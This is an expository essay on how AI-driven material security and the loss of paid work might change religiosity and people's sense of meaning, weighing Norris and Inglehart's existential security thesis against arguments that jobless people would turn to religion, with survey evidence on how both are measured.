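# How material security and the loss of work to AI could change religion and the sense of meaning

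## The question, and how religion and meaning are measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) could change two conditions that social scientists have long connected with religion. One is material security, which means being able to count on income, food, housing and health care. The other is paid work, which gives most adults their income and much of their daily routine, social contact and status. Suppose AI systems and the machines they run produced enough for everyone. Governments could then share out the proceeds regardless of who had earned them, for instance through a basic income. Income would no longer depend on having a job, and most paid work would end, though a few occupations would probably survive because customers prefer a human being.

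There are three competing predictions about religion in such a society. The political scientists Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart argue in their existential security thesis that religion weakens where people grow up able to take survival for granted, so security for all should weaken it. Writers who stress what a job gives besides pay expect people without work to look for purpose, company and routine in religion. Others expect people to become devoted to AI as a god, a spiritual being or a source of revelation. More than one of these predictions could come true at once, for different people or for different parts of religious life, so how researchers measure religion matters as much as the theories.

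### How far off the scenario is

By late 2026 AI had not ended most paid work anywhere. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), 59.3% of Americans aged 16 and over had a job in October, and unemployment stood at 4.1%. In November employers cut 6,000 jobs, though analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and unemployment still fell to 4.0% because people left the labour force. Economists disagreed about what this meant, according to Rainey (2026) in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. One thought the economy was so near full employment that few idle people were left to hire, while another saw a "shockingly weak" month with little hiring in most industries. Rainey mentioned AI mainly as a source of jobs, since heavy investment in it had helped manufacturers add 13,000. The International Labour Organization projected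 global unemployment of about 4.9% in 2026, or 186 million people, according to Lennon (2026) in *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply*.

The clearest sign of change is among people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed the payroll records of millions of US workers through June 2026 and found no displacement across the economy as a whole. But among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Firms had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing existing ones, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

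Researchers dispute how much of this AI caused. Iscenko and Millet (2026) rejected the AI explanation for an earlier version of the result. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call the patterns descriptive in the summary that came with the new version, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). The gap shrinks when they account for education, and part of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. In favor of the AI explanation, the gap kept widening well after interest rates had peaked, and it is concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. Even if AI caused all of it, the finding concerns access to first jobs in some occupations, which is far from an economy that runs without most of its workers.

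The economist Tyler Cowen expects no mass unemployment from AI. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a July 2026 talk at Google DeepMind, he argued that many jobs will still require humans and that institutions absorb new technology slowly. The United States, he noted, took forty years to make good use of electricity. He does expect more leisure. John Maynard Keynes predicted in the 1930s that his generation's grandchildren would work fifteen hours a week, but Cowen points out that they took the free time as longer retirements instead. He thinks AI will extend this pattern, with years of intense work followed by a long period of none. His forecast rests on economic reasoning and analogy, not measurement, but it usefully raises the possibility that people could become secure without stopping work, or that the two could happen decades apart.

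### Security and work as separate changes

AI could also remove jobs while the gains go to a few owners, so that people who lose their work lose their material security too. People can have both work and security, work without security, security without work, or neither, and large groups are already in each of these four positions.

| | In paid work | Not in paid work |
|---|---|---|
| **Secure** | Employees in rich countries with steady jobs | Retired people with good pensions; people living on wealth or on a partner's income |
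| **Insecure** | The working poor | Most unemployed people; people too ill to work who have little support |

Lennon reports that nearly 300 million workers live in extreme poverty, on less than three dollars a day, and that about 2.1 billion people work informally, with limited social protection.

In the scenario, everyone ends up in the upper right-hand cell, but people start from different places. A salaried employee in Denmark would keep her security and lose her job. A street vendor in a poor country would lose his work and become secure for the first time. If both traditional predictions are right, the vendor's new security would push him away from religion while the loss of his work pushed him towards it. Only the second pressure would be new for the employee, so a single forecast for religion after AI would hide the difference between them.

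Unemployed people are an obvious but imperfect group to study, because most of them have lost income along with work. This puts them in the lower right-hand cell, diagonally across from the secure employees with whom researchers usually compare them. If unemployed people turned out to be more religious than employees, the cause could be either insecurity or the loss of purpose. Yet these two explanations lead to opposite predictions about a society in which nobody works and nobody is poor. A better test would compare people who are equally secure and differ only in whether they work.

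Unemployed people also differ from people in the scenario because they usually still expect to work, and they live in a society where most adults their age do. The official definition of unemployment covers only people who had no work in the survey week, were available for it and had looked for it in the previous four weeks (people awaiting recall from a layoff need not have looked). Many are out of work only briefly. Of the 7.1 million unemployed Americans in October 2026, 2.2 million had been unemployed for less than five weeks. About 105 million people were outside the labour force, and only 6.0 million of them wanted a job, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Retired people, students and parents at home make up much of this group. Many of them are closer to the scenario than the unemployed are, though their age, health or family duties set them apart in other ways.

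### Measuring religiosity

Religiosity means how religious a person or a society is. Surveys measure it in at least five ways: affiliation (the religion, if any, that people name as their own), attendance (how often they go to services), belief (in God, an afterlife and similar matters), private prayer, and importance (how much they say religion matters in their lives). These measures often move together, but not always, so a claim that religion is "declining" or "reviving" means little until we know which of them changed.

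In Ireland, a 1973–74 survey for the Catholic hierarchy found that 91% of respondents went to church every week. By 2008 the figure was 36%, according to the sociologist Brian Conway, who compares the surveys in *Is Ireland a nation of á la carte Catholics?* Over the same years belief in God fell only from 95% to 90%, belief in hell stayed at about half, and belief in life after death rose from 65% to 75%. A researcher could therefore report a collapse in religion or a modest rise, depending on whether they measured attendance or belief in an afterlife.

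Ireland also shows how much survey results depend on the wording of a question. Nic Ghiolla Phádraig (2009), in *Religion in Ireland*, found that 70% of Irish Catholics believed in God in 2008, down from 96% in 1973. She used a question with six possible answers and counted only people who believed in God without doubts or despite them. Another 14% believed at some times and not at others, and 9% believed in a higher power but not in a personal God. With these groups included, the total exceeds 90%, so the two accounts probably differ more over what counts as belief than over what the Irish believe. Private prayer also declined. More than 70% of respondents prayed several times a week in 1991, but fewer than half did in 1998 and 2008. Beliefs, some of them looser than before, survived the fall in attendance, but a private religious life had hardly replaced the public one.

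Attendance seems to weaken first in many other places. *The three stages of religious decline around the world* (Stolz, de Graaf and colleagues, 2025) compared adults under 40 with older adults in 111 countries and territories. In highly religious countries, the young differ mainly in attending services less. In moderately religious ones, they also rate religion as less important and are less likely to have an affiliation. In the most secular ones, the remaining difference is mainly in affiliation. Senegal is at an early point in this sequence. There, 78% of older adults attend weekly and younger adults are 14 percentage points less likely to, yet almost everyone in both groups calls religion very important (Hackett, 2025, *How religion declines around the world*). These are gaps between age groups at one moment, and a measured fall over time would be stronger evidence. Stolz and colleagues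 also did not track belief, which can outlast even affiliation. In six countries covered by Pew Research Center's *Catholicism Has Declined in Latin America Over the Past Decade*, the Catholic share fell by at least nine percentage points, but about nine in ten adults or more still believe in God.

Stolz and colleagues explain the order by how much time and energy each part of religion takes. Going to services takes the most, and keeping a religious label takes almost none. If they are right, the end of paid work would make it easier to attend services, since people would have more time. A rise in attendance among people without jobs would therefore be ambiguous, because they might have found faith or might just want somewhere to go on a weekday morning. Measures of belief, prayer and the importance of religion would help to distinguish these explanations.

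### Measuring meaning in life

Meaning in life is a person's sense that their life has purpose, makes sense and matters. Researchers measure it by asking people, since no outside observer can check it. The most widely used instrument is the Meaning in Life Questionnaire, which the psychologist Michael Steger and colleagues published in 2006. People rate ten statements from 1 (absolutely untrue) to 7 (absolutely true). Five concern the presence of meaning, such as whether the respondent understands what their life is about, and five concern the search for it. The two are scored separately because a person can lack meaning without looking for it, or have plenty and still look for more. This distinction matters for the prediction that people without work will turn to religion, because those who lack meaning but aren't searching for it might just be bored.

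Large population surveys rarely have room for ten statements and often use a single question. The Gallup World Poll has asked people in many countries a yes-or-no question about whether their life has an important purpose or meaning. Britain's Office for National Statistics asks people to rate from 0 to 10 how worthwhile they feel the things they do in life are. The British question is about activities, so losing a job may affect the answers to it more directly. The Gallup question is broader, and many religions offer a ready answer to it. A link between religion and answering "yes" could arise because religion gives people meaning, because people with a sense of purpose stay in religious communities, or because believers are used to talking about their lives in these terms.

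None of these questions measures quite what Cowen means when he predicts that people will be "drenched in meaning" while they rebuild their institutions around AI. He means that they will experience high stakes, novelty and absorbing work, to the point of exhaustion. Someone living through that might or might not report that their life makes sense.

### Four kinds of evidence

The simplest way to test a theory about security and religion is to compare countries. Norris and Inglehart found that people in poor agrarian societies attend services more, pray more and give religion more importance than people in rich post-industrial ones. But rich countries also have more schooling, bigger cities and better medicine, and these go together so closely that statistics can hardly separate their effects. Molteni reviewed the research in *Rising Security and Religious Decline* (2024) and counted this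 among the theory's main weaknesses.

Researchers can instead compare individuals within one country, such as people with and without jobs. This removes differences in national history but not in age, health or upbringing. A pattern that holds between countries also may not hold between people within them. Molteni notes that in poor countries both rich and poor people tend to be fairly religious, while in rich countries both tend to be fairly secular. How religious people are seems to depend more on the society they live in than on their own wealth.

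A stronger method is the panel survey, which interviews the same people repeatedly. Each person is compared with their earlier self, so a religious childhood, for example, cannot explain a change at the age of 45. In British and German panels, Molteni found that the death of a partner was the only event that could raise religiosity even slightly. Panel studies can still mislead when two things change together, as when an illness makes someone lose their job and also start praying.

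Natural experiments, which are real events or rules that change some people's circumstances almost at random, deal with that problem best. An earthquake struck New Zealand between the 2009 and 2011 waves of a panel survey, and the psychologists Chris Sibley and Joseph Bulbulia found that religious faith rose in the region it hit hardest and declined elsewhere. People's faith did not affect where the earthquake struck, so the difference is much easier to attribute to the disaster. A lottery win is a gentler example. The results are narrow, though, because each comes from one shock in one place and usually covers a short time.

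The existential security thesis is about how people grow up. Molteni stresses that most people acquire their religiosity in childhood, through religious socialization (learning belief and practice, mainly from parents), and change little afterwards. An adult who becomes secure at 40 may keep going to church while her children never start. A panel study that followed her for ten years would find no effect, while a comparison of generations might find a large one, and both results could be correct. The evidence on work is limited in a different way, because nearly all of it concerns people who are without a job while most of their neighbours still have one.

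## Why secure people may need religion less

*Sacred and Secular* (Norris and Inglehart, 2004) argues that the demand for religion varies a great deal, chiefly with how dangerous life is. The book revived the idea, which many sociologists had given up, that modern life erodes religion. Older versions of that idea held that science made faith implausible, but Norris and Inglehart found that the societies with the most confidence in science were the more religious ones. By contrast, the sociologists Rodney Stark and Roger Finke had argued that people everywhere want religion about equally, and that church attendance is higher where churches compete for members and lower where state subsidies have made the clergy complacent.

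Existential security, in their sense, is wider than material security, because war, epidemics and natural disasters can threaten survival just as poverty can.

### How danger creates a demand for religion

The argument starts with the threats people face in poor countries: hunger, unsafe water, untreated disease, floods and droughts. Their governments can often do little to help. Economic development removes many of these threats, but only if the gains spread. Norris and Inglehart name Nigeria, Venezuela and Saudi Arabia as countries where growth mostly enriched an elite.

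Threats to survival cause anxiety, and religion relieves it. Nearly all major religions teach that a higher power will make things turn out well, in this world or the next, for those who follow the rules. Norris and Inglehart argue that this belief reduces stress and lets people concentrate on their immediate problems. Farmers prayed for rain because their crops depended on it, but factory workers had no such reason to pray for output. After the discovery of antibiotics, even disease looked like something people could control.

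Anxious people also want strict rules. Someone who is barely getting by has little margin for error and needs to know what to expect from others, so firm commandments about family, sex and authority are comforting. People who grew up safe can tolerate more ambiguity, and the same commandments may seem needless to them.

Finally, children who grow up safer than their parents did feel less need of religion, and later have less of it to pass on. Inglehart (2020) reported in *Religion's Sudden Decline* that the best predictor of how religious a country was around 2018 was its infant mortality in 1980. This is consistent with childhood conditions mattering most, but countries where many infants died in 1980 also differed from the others in schooling, family size and much else.

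Norris and Inglehart could observe living conditions and religiosity much better than the anxiety that they thought connected them. In *Are High Levels of Existential Security Conducive to Secularization?*, a reply to their critics, they tried to fill this gap with a Gallup index of the poverty people had experienced and survey questions about the risks they perceived. They again concluded that rising security weakens religion in post-industrial societies.

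Norris and Inglehart's second premise is that a religious tradition goes on shaping a society's values after most people have stopped practising. When they wrote, only about 5% of Swedes went to church weekly, yet Swedes still shared a recognizably Protestant outlook with Norwegians and Danes, because schools and the mass media had replaced the church in passing it on. Dutch Catholics had more in common with Dutch Protestants than with Catholics in France or Spain. An Estonian colleague described Estonians to them as Lutheran atheists and Russians as Orthodox atheists. Attitudes to work are among the values that Norris and Inglehart trace to these traditions, so secular people in historically Protestant countries might find it harder than others to live without a job.

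### Why the United States was both rich and religious

The United States, rich but religious, was the standard objection to any theory that prosperity weakens religion. Norris and Inglehart (2006), in *Sellers or Buyers in Religious Markets?*, replied that many people in a rich country can still be insecure. Americans worried more than Europeans about losing medical coverage, being fired arbitrarily, or having to choose between a job and a newborn child. Scandinavians paid higher taxes to fund comprehensive health care, social services and pensions.

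To test this, they compared 18 rich countries by their Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality that runs from 0 (all households have the same income) to 100 (one household has all the income). More unequal countries were more religious, with a correlation of 0.50 for attendance and 0.61 for prayer, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. Within the United States, 66% of the poorest group prayed daily, compared with 47% of the richest.

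These figures fit the explanation but do little to prove it. The correlations cover only 18 countries and do not account for other differences between them. Attendance was also higher where the state regulated religion less, a measure favoured by Stark and Finke's side. That correlation was 0.43, which is not statistically significant in so small a sample but is not clearly weaker than 0.50 either. Nearly half of the best-off Americans prayed every day, although they presumably had the insurance and savings that others lacked. Norris and Inglehart can answer that people respond to the insecurity around them as well as to their own, and they suspect that the insecurity of the whole society matters more.

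The United States has since become much less religious. The share of adults who call religion an important part of their daily life fell from 66% in 2015 to 49% in 2025, according to a Gallup report by Vigers and Ray. Only 14 of more than 160 countries have had a drop of over 15 points in any ten-year period since 2007. The World Values Survey at first overcounted non-religious Americans because answers from a mobile phone app were miscoded. In the corrected data, the share of Americans who do not believe in God still rose from around 6% early in the century to almost 23% in 2020, according to *Global, regional and country-level trends in religiosity and atheism* (2021).

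This decline is hard to explain if insecurity makes people more religious. Inglehart and Norris (2017), in *Trump and the Populist Authoritarian Parties*, argued that the less-educated half of the population in rich countries had been losing income and security for 40 years. Young Americans who left religion after 2007 had mostly grown up during those years, so a generational delay does not obviously explain the decline, and some other cause must have contributed.

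### Inglehart's argument about fertility norms

Inglehart proposed one explanation in *Religion's Sudden Decline*. For most of history, so many children died that the average woman had to have five to eight to keep the population stable. Nearly all the major religions therefore discouraged contraception, abortion, divorce and homosexuality, and those without such rules gradually disappeared. Once almost all infants survive, a society no longer needs these rules. People who learned them as absolute moral truths still follow them, but their children and grandchildren increasingly don't. Because the rules are closely tied to religion, Inglehart argues, people who abandon them tend to lose their faith as well.

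The argument also accounts for the speed of the change. The wish to fit in slows change while most people hold the old norms, then speeds it up once the new norms become dominant. Inglehart thinks most rich countries recently passed this tipping point. Of the 49 countries he followed, 33 became more religious between 1981 and 2007, but 43 became less religious between 2007 and 2020.

It is hard to tell which change comes first, though. Someone who stops believing for an unrelated reason will probably also stop following religious rules about sex, which would produce much the same survey results. Inglehart himself named further causes in *Why is religion suddenly declining?* (2020), an article for Oxford University Press. The Republican Party's adoption of conservative Christian positions drove young liberals away from religion, and reports of sexual abuse by priests cost the Catholic Church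 members. Neither has much to do with security, so whatever part of the American decline they explain does not support the thesis.

### When the state takes over the work of congregations

State welfare may also draw people away from religion by replacing the practical help churches offer. Churches ran almshouses, hospices and schools long before governments did, and some people went to church partly for the help. Gill and Lundsgaarde (2004), in *State Welfare Spending and Religiosity*, argue that when the state offers the same help, people whose interest in spiritual matters was never strong attend less. This can happen even if no one feels less anxious. According to Khan's summary in *God & welfare*, they found that countries which spent more of their national income on welfare had lower attendance and more non-religious people, even after adjusting for income per head, urbanization and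 other factors.

Congregations still partly protect households when their income suddenly falls. In the United States, taking part in religion smooths about 35% of income shocks, according to research cited in *The Political Economy of Beliefs*. But state and church are imperfect substitutes. *Religiosity and State Welfare* used the Catholic abuse scandals, which reduced religiosity for reasons unrelated to welfare policy, as a natural experiment. People in places with more scandals said they wanted less government provision of social services, although they should have wanted more if they simply wanted help from somewhere. Yet they also voted more for Democrats, and state welfare spending rose, though not by enough to replace the lost Catholic charity.

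The two mechanisms lead to different forecasts. If religion relieves anxiety, security should weaken prayer and belief, mostly over generations. If congregations are a kind of insurance, attendance could fall within a few years of a basic income being introduced, while belief changes little.

### What the thesis predicts for AI abundance

Suppose AI made everyone materially secure in 2040. If Norris and Inglehart are right, most adults alive then would keep roughly the religion they grew up with. The first people born into security would turn 18 in 2058. In a country with the age structure of today's Europe, they and those born after them would not make up half of all adults until about 2090. That would happen somewhat sooner in poorer countries, where adults are younger on average.

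Some of the effect might show earlier. Inglehart and Norris describe surveys in six West European countries from 1970 to 2008 that tracked whether people put economic and physical security above goals such as free expression. Differences between generations lasted almost 40 years, but a recession made every generation more concerned with security until the economy recovered. If religiosity behaves the same way, sudden abundance would produce a small dip among existing adults and a much larger fall as younger generations replaced them.

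Religion should decline most where life is now most dangerous. Abundance would change a great deal for children in Nigeria but little for children in Denmark, who already grow up secure. It would probably change something for Americans if it also reduced inequality. The fertility argument supports the same conclusion, because infant mortality has been low in rich countries for decades and can still fall a long way only in poor ones.

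Norris and Inglehart still do not expect religion to vanish. They note that most Europeans still believed in God or called themselves Protestant or Catholic long after religion had lost its influence on their daily lives. Secularization in rich countries has also not made the world as a whole less religious, because secular societies have had too few children to replace themselves, while birth rates in the most religious ones were two or three times the replacement level. If everyone became secure, those birth rates would tend to fall too, and religion would lose its demographic advantage.

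### Would people feel secure?

The prediction depends on people taking their income for granted, and Inglehart and Norris, who proposed the thesis, doubted that AI would let them. In what they call "Artificial Intelligence Society", computers can do almost anyone's job, and the gains go almost entirely to the people at the top unless governments redistribute them. In a Moscow lecture, *Trump and the Xenophobic Populist Parties*, Inglehart (2017) described market forces moving towards "an economy that doesn't need a human workforce".

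They argue that industrial workers won welfare states because factories needed them and because they could organize, strike and vote. People whose labour nobody needs would keep only the vote. Inglehart and Norris cite the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that most Americans' preferences have almost no effect on policy when the richest tenth want something else. Even a generous monthly payment from a government or an AI company could leave people uneasy, because the provider could cut it.

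Dependence need not cause insecurity, however. Swedish pensioners depend on the state for much of their income, and the Nordic welfare states are among Inglehart's best examples of secure societies. People probably feel secure when they have good reason to expect the payments to continue. They would have good reason to trust a legal entitlement that has survived several changes of government, but not a company's promise in its first year. People might therefore take a generation to trust a new system enough to stop worrying, which would delay the religious decline even further.

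If the gains from AI stayed with a few owners, the thesis would predict that religion would grow. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Inglehart wrote that decades of insecurity, or a lasting depression, would reverse recent cultural changes. Mass unemployment without redistribution would create this kind of insecurity.

Defenders of the thesis could therefore accept either outcome. Inglehart made this kind of reply in *After Postmaterialism* to a critic, Brym, who had treated movements away from the expected values as a refutation. Inglehart wrote that his theory predicts such values only where security is rising. The reply is fair, but it could also be used to excuse any result, because one can always find some hidden insecurity among people who are still religious. To guard against that, researchers would have to measure security before they look at religion, for example by asking people whether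 they worry about paying for food or medicine.

### Does the thesis cover the fear of death?

Abundance from AI could end poverty, but people would still die. Norris and Inglehart write mainly about premature death from hunger, disease or disaster. They argue that the great theological questions, which would include what happens after death, always concerned a fairly small group, while most people wanted reassurance that they would survive. If they are right, religion should weaken as people become more secure, even though everyone will still die eventually.

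Surveys between 1947 and 2001 mostly support Norris and Inglehart's argument. Belief in life after death fell in 13 of the 17 countries for which they had data. In Norway, for example, it fell from 71% to 43%. But such belief evidently does not depend on hardship alone, because it rose from 18% to 32% in Japan and from 46% to 61% in Italy, which both became far richer and safer over those decades. It also rose in the United States, from 68% to 76%.

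Norris and Inglehart's defenders can reasonably answer that most people in a rich country now reach middle age without burying a child or a sibling, so death seems distant to them. That could be why infant mortality predicts religiosity so well. Better medicine would make death more distant still. The old and the bereaved would still fear it, and that fear would sustain some religion, but children would seldom encounter it while forming their beliefs.

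Inglehart does think people have one need that security cannot remove. He argues that people look for patterns and explanations and want a coherent system of beliefs, though not necessarily a religious one. As evidence, he cites the Nordic countries and the Netherlands, where religion has declined rapidly while people remain trusting, tolerant and satisfied with their lives. Most working-age adults in those countries also have jobs. When he and Norris considered how governments should spend the wealth that AI produces, they proposed paying people to do meaningful jobs in health care, education, research and the arts, rather than giving them an income without work.

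## Why people without work may turn to religion

Inglehart and Norris's proposal to pay people for meaningful jobs makes most sense if a job gives people something that money can't. Writers who expect a religious revival start from the same idea. They argue that work supplies much of the meaning in people's lives, and that a guaranteed income would replace the wages but not the meaning. People would then look for meaning in religion, and religious communities could take them in. Reuben Siegman, then a student, made this whole argument no later than February 2018 in *Religious Revival in an Automated Future*, an article for the Washington University Political Review. He predicted that job loss would make religion "more popular than ever" in America.

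All four steps have to hold for the same person. If, for illustration, each step held for four in five of the people who reached it, about 41% of those who lost their work would end up in a religious community. If each step held for only half, about 6% would, which would still be a big change in a country as secular as Sweden.

### What a job gives besides pay

The best-known account of what people lose with a job comes from the social psychologist Marie Jahoda, who in the 1930s had helped study Marienthal, an Austrian village where the factory had closed. The manifest function of a job, the one everybody recognizes, is earning a living. Jahoda also identified five latent functions, which are benefits other than the ones people take a job to get. A job divides up the day and the week. It brings people into regular contact with others outside their family, and it involves them in purposes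 they couldn't achieve alone, such as running a hospital. It gives them status and part of their identity. It also keeps them active even when they don't feel like it.

Jahoda thought people could find some of these things elsewhere, but she knew of no other institution that combined them all with such a strong reason to turn up. A woman who joins a choir gets company and a timetable, but she can skip a rehearsal without losing her income. If work is good for people partly because they have to do it, they may struggle to get the same benefits from activities they choose.

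Of these benefits, shared purpose and status directly affect whether people feel that their lives have a point and that they matter. A timetable and regular activity have much less effect on this, and people can get both without a job, for example by walking a dog every day. Some people who lose their jobs may therefore be lonely or bored without feeling that life is meaningless.

Moshe Koppel, an Israeli computer scientist and Talmud scholar, worries mainly about people with interesting jobs. In *Is AI the Printing Press of the Twenty-First Century?*, a panel discussion printed in Jewish Action in spring 2026, he said AI would be "an absolute catastrophe" for people who find meaning in creative work. He thought that was most people, though he gave no figures. He said people whose jobs are drudgery would be happy to be rid of them. He expects firms to keep their current staff and stop hiring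 the young, much as Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found in the most exposed occupations.

Economists used to think that machines could take over routine tasks but not non-routine ones, such as creative work. By 2023, when *Work and meaning in the age of AI* was published, machines were already making diagnoses, drafting contracts and composing music. People can also lose a sense of meaning before they lose their jobs. On the panel with Koppel, the historian Malka Simkovich described a colleague who had asked ChatGPT for an article based on his own scholarship, in the style of Malcolm Gladwell. The article was so good that he gave up writing, though he planned to keep teaching.

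### Careers as a substitute religion

Some writers think that careers have taken over part of religion's role. The sociologist Carolyn Chen studied technology workers in Silicon Valley for her book *Work Pray Code* (2022). Some had been religious before they moved there and drifted away as their jobs absorbed their time and energy. Their employers offered meals, coaching, meditation and a sense of mission, which met needs that a congregation might have met. In *The Atlantic* in 2019, the journalist Derek Thompson described "workism", the belief that work should be the centre of a person's identity and purpose as well as a way to earn money. He found it mainly among college-educated Americans, and thought it made them miserable because few jobs can meet that expectation.

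If careers drew these people away from religion, the end of careers might send them back. This assumes that devotion lasts even when its object is gone. *AI as Liberation*, a 2026 essay in the American religious magazine First Things, makes that assumption explicit by comparing spiritual energy to physical energy, which can change form but can't be destroyed. But no such law applies to devotion, and people who stop caring about their careers may not care as intensely about anything else. And if religion had already weakened for other reasons, such as greater security, then careers only replaced it afterward, and losing them would not restore people's faith. Chen's workers are also far from typical, and a warehouse worker who never looked to his job for salvation has less devotion to redirect.

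### Why a basic income might not be enough

Siegman's evidence that money can't replace work came from American towns that had lost their industry. Andrew McAfee, who studies technology and the economy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had visited such towns and found that people had enough to live on but had lost dignity, community and purpose. Siegman also cited the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who linked the loss of industrial jobs to a rise in deaths from suicide, drugs and alcohol among white Americans without a college education. Siegman attributed these deaths to despair rather than poverty.

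Unlike in these towns, nobody would have to explain why they had no job if almost everybody stopped working and had a good income. People might then feel much less shame and have less need for a new source of status, but they would still have to find a timetable and a shared purpose.

Keynes thought that even comfortable people would struggle with leisure. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* quotes his remark that no country could look forward to an age of leisure and abundance "without a dread", because people had been trained too long to strive and not to enjoy. He found the example of the wealthy classes of his day depressing. They had money and free time, so they resemble people who are materially secure but have lost their work to AI more closely than the residents of a declining factory town do. However, Keynes was relying on his impressions rather than measurements.

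### Why religion rather than a hobby

People who want company and a purpose could find them in gardening or politics as well as religion. Koppel (2025), in an essay for the Jewish magazine *Tablet*, makes a careful case for religion, proposing the demanding study of Torah as a vocation if automation takes away much of people's work. Students argue over difficult passages of Talmud with a partner who won't let them take shortcuts. They have teachers and pupils, and daily prayer and the weekly Sabbath structure their time.

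Religious obligation gives Koppel a possible answer to Jahoda's point about compulsion. Observant Jews consider themselves obliged to keep dietary laws and say fixed prayers, whether or not they feel like it. They also depend on one another, because communal prayer traditionally requires ten adults, and one absence can prevent the other nine from holding a full service. An unemployed man who joins such a group has to be somewhere in the morning, and others will notice if he isn't there.

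Koppel concedes that sport, armies, orchestras and serious crafts also teach attention and perseverance. He thinks Judaism has the advantage of covering the whole of life and asking for commitment rather than talent. That would matter if millions of people needed something to do, since few of them could play in an orchestra. But a religious obligation binds only those who accept it. Someone who starts keeping the Sabbath for the structure can stop when it becomes irksome, much as he could leave a choir. Religious obligation is most like a job for people who believe that God requires it of them, and losing a job does not obviously produce that belief.

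### Whether religious communities could take people in

Most congregations offer an hour or two of worship a week, which would fill only a small part of the time once spent on a full-time job. The kollel, an institute where men, usually married, study Talmud full time on a stipend, can fill the whole week. Koppel told the panel that the kollel resembles a future society in which people have so much leisure that they find meaning in learning for its own sake. Simkovich doubted that Jews were any better prepared than other communities of faith. Christian and Buddhist monasteries also organize entire days around religion. However, all these institutions serve small minorities, and most require more commitment than people who lose their jobs may want to make.

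People who grew up without religion would need someone to teach them. Koppel stresses that Judaism passes from person to person through practice as well as through texts. He thinks AI can help beginners by finding and translating sources and by connecting study partners who live far apart. But he warns that it could also do the summarizing and analysis for them, so that they would appear to be studying without learning to think. His organization, Dicta, built an automated rabbi that does this kind of work for users, and the next version is meant to supply more sources and fewer conclusions.

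Cowen expects people to take their questions about scripture to AI instead of to priests, rabbis and imams, who would lose some authority. He also guesses that about 2% of people might use AI to write their own sacred books, many of them additions to existing religions. If so, some people searching for meaning could become religious without joining a group. This might give them a purpose, but it would not replace the company they had at work.

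### Cheaper hours

Religious attendance could rise even if people without work found life no less meaningful. In a 1975 paper, the economists Corry Azzi and Ronald Ehrenberg modelled how households divide their time between paid work, religious activity and everything else to get the most out of this life and the next. In the model, an hour at church costs whatever the person could have earned in that hour. For someone who earns $30 an hour, a weekly service that takes two and a half hours with travel costs $75, or $3,900 a year. If nobody will pay for her work any more, she gives up no earnings by attending, only other uses of her time.

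The model also gives a possible reason why older people attend services more. An hour of worship at 70 can count as much towards salvation as an hour at 30, so people have reason to put worship off, particularly while their wages are rising. Without wages, they would have one less reason to wait. But if AI also made people live much longer, they could put worship off for longer.

The effect on attendance might still be small, because many services take place at weekends, when plenty of employees couldn't have earned anything anyway. People would also have more time for fishing and video games as well as for church, and the model takes their preferences among these as given. It therefore gives a reason to expect more attendance from people who already like going, and much less reason to expect new believers.

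### Who predicts a revival

*AI as Liberation* places its hope for a religious revival mainly in the educated elite. It draws on the sociologist Michael Young, who coined the word "meritocracy" in 1958 and warned that people in such a society would treat success as a virtue in itself. A young doctor who defines herself by her degree, for example, will see software read scans faster than she can. This may humble people like her and lead them to realize that they matter because God created them. The essay concludes that "with a little luck" there could be "a new great awakening", a phrase that recalls the mass Protestant revivals of early America.

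Koppel had called the loss of creative work a catastrophe, and in *Tablet* he expressly declined to predict a revival, though the essay presents him as an ally who expects "only good things" once jobs disappear. He wrote only that a technology which drains away something human can create a demand for practices that restore it. He mentioned two tentative signs, which he said proved nothing: families with no history of ritual who had come to value a Friday evening without screens, and beginners in different cities who met online each week to discuss a text.

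*The Spiritual Windfall of AI*, another 2026 essay, published in First Things, leaves open whether people freed from work will relearn prayer, study, family life and obligation or numb themselves with amusements. It cites Shlomo Chaim Kesselman, a Hasidic rabbi who predicted in the 1970s that someone would invent a machine that was a great scholar. Everyone would then understand, he wrote, that even study was not the purpose of life unless it came from fear of Heaven. According to tradition, the Vilna Gaon, an eighteenth-century rabbi, turned away angels who offered to teach him, because the struggle to learn was the point. On this view, human study keeps its value even if a machine is the better scholar.

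Neither essay gives a date or a measure of religiosity, so it would be hard to prove either wrong. Siegman was more definite and said that America was "bound to have a religious renewal" within decades. Americans have become less religious since then, but the mass job loss his forecast depended on hasn't happened.

### The Pope's defence of work

Pope Leo XIV (2026) defends work as a matter of human dignity in paragraphs 148 to 154 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching). He treats unemployment as a problem and warns that people are impoverished without work, but he does not forecast that those who lose their jobs will come to church. He agrees with the revival writers about what people would lose, but he wants to protect work rather than prepare for life without it.

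*Magnifica Humanitas*, a commentary on the website Catholic Stand, criticises the pope for relying on the categories of 1891 and 1981, when Leo XIII and John Paul II issued encyclicals on labour. Teaching about fair pay is of little use where hardly anyone earns a wage. But John Paul II used the word "work" for all manual and intellectual activity, and held that its value comes chiefly from the person who does it. By that standard, a retired man who grows vegetables is working, even if a machine could grow better ones. Catholics could therefore defend work in a society without jobs, as long as people still found something worth doing.

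Jewish writers also disagree on this point. Mosaic's *Jews Shouldn't Take the AI Hype at Face Value* (2024), a reply to an earlier essay by Koppel, accepts that people are not made merely to labour. But it cites the biblical command to cultivate the garden, and the advice in Ecclesiastes to find enjoyment in toil, as reasons to hesitate before automating work for efficiency and profit. Koppel relies on the Sabbath to structure the week, but the Sabbath is a rest from six days of labour, and it might serve this purpose less well if those days were free too.

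### If AI makes hobbies pointless too

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) asks what would happen if AI could do everything better than people, including the things they do for themselves. He calls this a "post-instrumental" condition, in which human effort serves no practical purpose. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, Bostrom considers the loss of jobs a "relatively superficial" problem by comparison. A culture could deal with it by teaching people to enjoy not only spirituality but also art, sport, nature and conversation.

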